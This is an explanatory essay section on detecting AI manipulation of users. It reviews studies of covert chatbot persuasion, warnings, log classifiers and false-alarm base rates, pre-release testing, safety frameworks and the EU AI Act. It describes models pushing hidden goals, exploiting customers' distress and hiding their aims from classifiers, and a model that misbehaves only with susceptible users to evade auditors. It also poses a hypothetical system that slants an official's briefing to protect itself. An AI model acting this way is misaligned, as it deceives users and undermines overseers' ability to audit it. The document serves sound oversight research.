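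### What the person notices

In the eight-week stealth experiment, where opinions barely moved, Velez and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the chatbot. People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it 0.128 SD higher than the control group did on "trying to persuade" them, and 0.120 SD higher on seeming biased. They were 0.113 SD less willing to continue using it. But they trusted it as much as the control group did, and used it about as much during the experiment.

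These differences are very small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the stealth group would suspect persuasion more strongly than a random member of the control group about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For the openly persuasive conversation, where the difference was 1.55 SD, the figure is about 86 per cent. One user's suspicion is therefore poor evidence of a hidden instruction. A survey of 2,000 people detected the difference only because some of them had an unmodified chatbot. If a company gave every user the same slanted model, there would be no control group.

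To avoid suspicion, the researchers used a second model to check each mention of basic income. If a closing paragraph looked forced, the system deleted it before the participant saw it. Clumsier attempts are easy to spot. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed immediately.

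People can also resist influence they haven't noticed. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80 per cent flagged none of the manipulative ones. Those who had no help went along with the chatbot's steering 71.7 per cent of the time. The rate was 53.7 per cent in a group that got a warning from an animated dog whenever a separate model detected manipulation. Yet the warned group did not flag significantly more replies or report more awareness of manipulation afterwards.

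Making people write a response to each warning did not clearly help, and neither did briefing them beforehand, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Flattery was the hardest tactic to notice and the most effective, with people flagging it 4 per cent of the time and complying 77 per cent of the time.

People can also feel more influenced by an AI without trusting it less. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. When it fitted its arguments to a participant's circumstances and values, the share who reconsidered rose from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent. These participants felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as less trustworthy or its advice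 as less correct.

They had no obvious reason to, since several rankings were defensible and people often want advice that suits their situation. Good advice also makes people feel influenced, so the feeling is weak evidence of manipulation. Even people who correctly suspect manipulation may not be able to protect themselves, because, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) points out, learning that an AI is manipulating you does not tell you how to resist. The police commissioner, for example, might respond by asking the system that briefed him whether its briefing was fair.

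### Warnings and lessons

A short warning can help even if it isn't about the particular conversation. In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a model that was trying to change their views. Some first read a one-paragraph warning that language models can make honest mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Without the warning, people's views moved by about eight points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut that movement by 48 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 37 to 60 per cent.

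Telling people which side the AI would take made no further detectable difference. The warning also did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally, which suggests they did not simply decide to distrust everything. But they read it just before a single conversation, and they might not remember it months later. Repeating it might not solve this, since people get used to warnings. It is also unclear whether the warning would make people resist accurate arguments too, such as those that talk somebody out of a conspiracy theory.

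Lessons might last longer than a warning. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that students need to experience AI failures for themselves, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. His course has them sort tasks by risk and decide whether to accept an answer, verify it or take it to an expert. He reports that his students became more discriminating, but his observations were informal and he says the approach is untested for AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies on older media, with 7,286 people in total, in which similar training helped people recognise emotional manipulation but helped them tell true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

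### Screening the logs

A company can search its logs for manipulation with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to score new text. If a conversation scores above some threshold, the classifier flags it for a person to read.

For *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) needed examples where they knew a hidden goal had changed a model's advice. They wrote 540 everyday scenarios with two options each, recorded which option a model recommended when left alone, and then told it to promote the other one. In one scenario, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when left alone, but when told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option they were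 told to, and 12 of them exploited customers' distress or money troubles to do so.

The classifiers then had to separate replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. The best classifier was right 79 per cent of the time from the reply alone and 83 per cent when it also had the customer's message, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. General-purpose models without special training averaged at most 62 per cent. That classifier missed more cases when the customer was vulnerable, perhaps because comforting someone about a problem and exploiting it use many of the same words.

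Finding out why a model had pushed an option was harder. When the instructions also told the model to hide its goal, the classifiers could barely tell goal-driven pushes from those that models made unprompted. Given one of each at random, the classifier scored the goal-driven one higher 61 per cent of the time for the open models in its training data and 53 per cent for closed models that were not. Two people who tried the task on 50 replies got 56 and 66 per cent right. Training the classifier on replies to a mix of instructions, including one to hide the goal, raised the figure for closed models to 84 per cent, but nobody has a comparable set of examples of misaligned models hiding their own aims.

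When the researchers told models to give only plain facts, the original classifier did no better than chance at identifying the hidden goal. This style is the closest to the commissioner's briefing, in which every sentence is true. To find the evidence missing from the briefing, a classifier would also need the auditor's report.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better classifier would produce mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,300 conversations is manipulative, which is the rate Sharma and colleagues found for severe reality distortion, a broader category. Suppose also that a screen catches 90 per cent of the manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In 1.3 million conversations, it would give these results:

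| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 12,990 | 1,286,010 | 1,299,000 |

Of the 13,890 flags, 900 are correct, or about 6.5 per cent. At five minutes per conversation, one person would need about 1,160 hours to read all the flagged conversations. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.07 per cent. If only one conversation in a million were manipulative, about one flag in 11,000 would be correct.

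A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. An independent screen with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged conversations, would leave 810 correct flags and about 130 false ones, so 86 per cent would be correct. But two classifiers that both misclassify sympathy as exploitation will flag many of the same harmless conversations. On average across different thresholds, about two in three flags from Jiang and colleagues' classifiers were correct, but 9.1 per cent of the replies in that test were exploitative, more than a hundred times the rate in the table.

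The same weak screen is much better at comparing models than at judging individual conversations. Suppose one version of a model never manipulates anyone and the next does so in 1 conversation in 1,300. Over 1.3 million conversations each, the screen would flag about 13,000 from the old version and 13,890 from the new one. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 330. The company would know that something had changed, though not which conversations were manipulative. It would also have to rule out a change in what users discuss, because new subjects that raised the false alarm rate from 1 to 1.07 per cent would produce the same gap.

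### Testing the model

Before releasing a model, a developer can also test how effectively it manipulates people and how often it tries to. Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model tried by having a second model search its replies for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. They had checked the second model's judgments against more than 5,000 human annotations.

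Leaving out evidence was not one of the eight cues, so a briefing like the commissioner's could pass the test. The researchers also gave the model a goal in every conversation, so the test cannot measure how often it would manipulate people for a goal it had acquired in training. Replacing the human participants with simulated ones would make testing cheaper, but the model used manipulative cues more often with simulated people than with real ones.

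Developers have begun to set thresholds for a model's ability to manipulate people. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, enough that it would reasonably be expected to add to severe harm. Before releasing such a model to outsiders, Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The framework describes the threshold as exploratory and does not specify how large a change counts as substantial.

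Google classes harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, and the safeguards it lists include verifying users and moderating their accounts. These safeguards don't address a model that pursues its own aim, and the framework does not require them when Google's staff use the model internally. A separate threshold for misalignment does cover risky internal uses. A model meets it by understanding its situation and being able to get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that the model would undermine human control. Persuading an overseer might count, but the framework doesn't mention it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation separately from loss of control.

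### Asking the same questions again

Outsiders can test a model without the developer's help. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. Covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the chatbot writes, so a company that wanted a larger effect would generally have to make the persuasion easier to detect.

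Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, show why tests are worth repeating. In August 2025 they published a test of whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics, such as radicalisation, when asked to. When they tested newer models in February 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's almost never complied on extreme topics, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request and was worse than its predecessor. The test measures whether a model obeys a harmful request, not whether it pursues its own aim, but an auditor could repeat a test for that in the same way.

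The commissioner could run a small audit himself. He could give his system the auditor's report twice, once unchanged and once with a competing product's name in place of the system's, and ask for a briefing on each. If the auditor's best evidence appeared only in the briefing about the competitor, he would have good reason to suspect the system of protecting itself. He would need to repeat the comparison several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

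These audits work badly against a model that manipulates only some people. Williams and colleagues trained a model that misbehaved only with users who seemed susceptible, so an auditor who used a new account and did not seem susceptible would have found nothing wrong. Auditors could replay the histories of consenting real users, but a capable model may recognise the replay as a test. Comparing a model with its earlier versions also reveals nothing if it has been slanted from the start.

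### What European law requires

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in harmful ways.

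The first ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, and the Act's preamble says the provider need not have intended the harm. The law could therefore cover a misaligned system that its developer believed to be honest. The harm would be difficult to prove, though. The commissioner's signature gives his system a larger role during a review, and the damage may come years later, after many other decisions. Akbulut and colleagues note that the law defines manipulation mainly by its outcome, and argue that tests before release must also examine the methods a model uses, because at that stage nobody has been harmed.

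The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that do not. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Providers who follow its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and singles out long exchanges in which people cannot detect the influence.

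This description covers both ways an AI might gain power through influence, winning over a few officials and gathering many followers. However, the code leaves much of the testing to the providers, and the available tests limit how good an assessment can be. A provider that measures only how far strangers' views shift in a ten-minute chat will learn little about a system's influence on an official who has relied on it for two years.

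### Trends across a society

If all these checks failed, the influence might still show up in statistics. Each year, researchers could ask a sample of people how much money they would have to be paid to give up their AI system for a month, which would measure exit costs in roughly Zablocki's sense. They could also count how many public bodies depend on the same provider, and measure the share of important decisions that officials approve after reading only the AI's summary.

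All three figures would probably rise if AI were simply improving. People would want more money to give up a better product. Public bodies may choose the same provider because it is cheap and reliable, and an official who has found no errors in 200 summaries has some reason not to check the next one. The figures would also rise under gradual disempowerment, where no system has a plan. They are therefore a more direct measure of how much damage a misaligned system could do than of whether one exists.

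The pattern of the increase would be more informative. If officials stop checking because a system is accurate, their checks should decline most for the kinds of decision where it makes the fewest mistakes. If checks decline most for decisions about auditing the system, its budget and proposals to replace it, accuracy is a less convincing explanation. This would not prove that the system had influenced them, since officials may find audits dull. An organisation could learn more by choosing 1 per cent of decisions at random and having people make them again without the AI. That would give it an estimate of the error rate that doesn't depend on the system's own reports.

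### Checklists and denials

People who tried to identify dangerous cults faced a similar problem, and many turned to checklists such as Lifton's eight themes. Steven Hassan, a former Moonie who became a prominent critic of cults, created another, the BITE model, which lists ways a group may control its members' behaviour, information, thoughts and emotions.

A strict monastery would match much of either list, since it sets the monks' hours, limits what they read, expects confession, and has its own vocabulary and a doctrine that members may not reject. Army basic training would match much of them too. The lists can identify environments that control people closely, but many people choose such environments and are glad they did. If harmless demanding groups greatly outnumber dangerous ones, most groups a checklist flags will be harmless, for the same reason that most of the flagged conversations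 were.

Such ideas can have serious consequences when officials rely on them. In the article summarised by Religion Watch, Introvigne and Respinti write that Hassan's influence has spread through the FBI's training on human trafficking, and that since 2023 the agency has targeted groups as different as the Mormon church and OneTaste, a company that taught sexual practices. But not all of these campaigners' examples are harmless. In 2025 a New York jury convicted OneTaste's founder of conspiracy to commit forced labour. The jury relied on evidence about how the company had treated particular people, which no checklist could supply.

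A checklist for AI manipulation would have the same weakness. It might include talking to a chatbot for hours every day, keeping the conversations private, repeating its phrases and getting angry when relatives criticise it. Some people in delusional spirals would match every item, but so might a housebound man who enjoys the chatbot's company and gets angry because his relatives are rude about it.

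Asking a user whether the chatbot has manipulated him would provide only weak evidence, because a manipulated user and a contented one would both probably say no. Testers judging a model can also repeat the mistake of the Argentine cases, where a denial counted as proof. A model that behaves well in a test may be hiding its aims, but if testers count good behaviour as a sign of hiding, no result could count in its favour.

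A fair test must be able to either raise or lower suspicion of influence, and the people running it should say beforehand what each result would mean. The housebound man could stop using the chatbot for a month and then reread his old conversations. The commissioner could have officers who do not use his system review ten of the decisions it recommended, along with the original documents. If the officers would have made nearly all the same decisions, he should suspect the system less.
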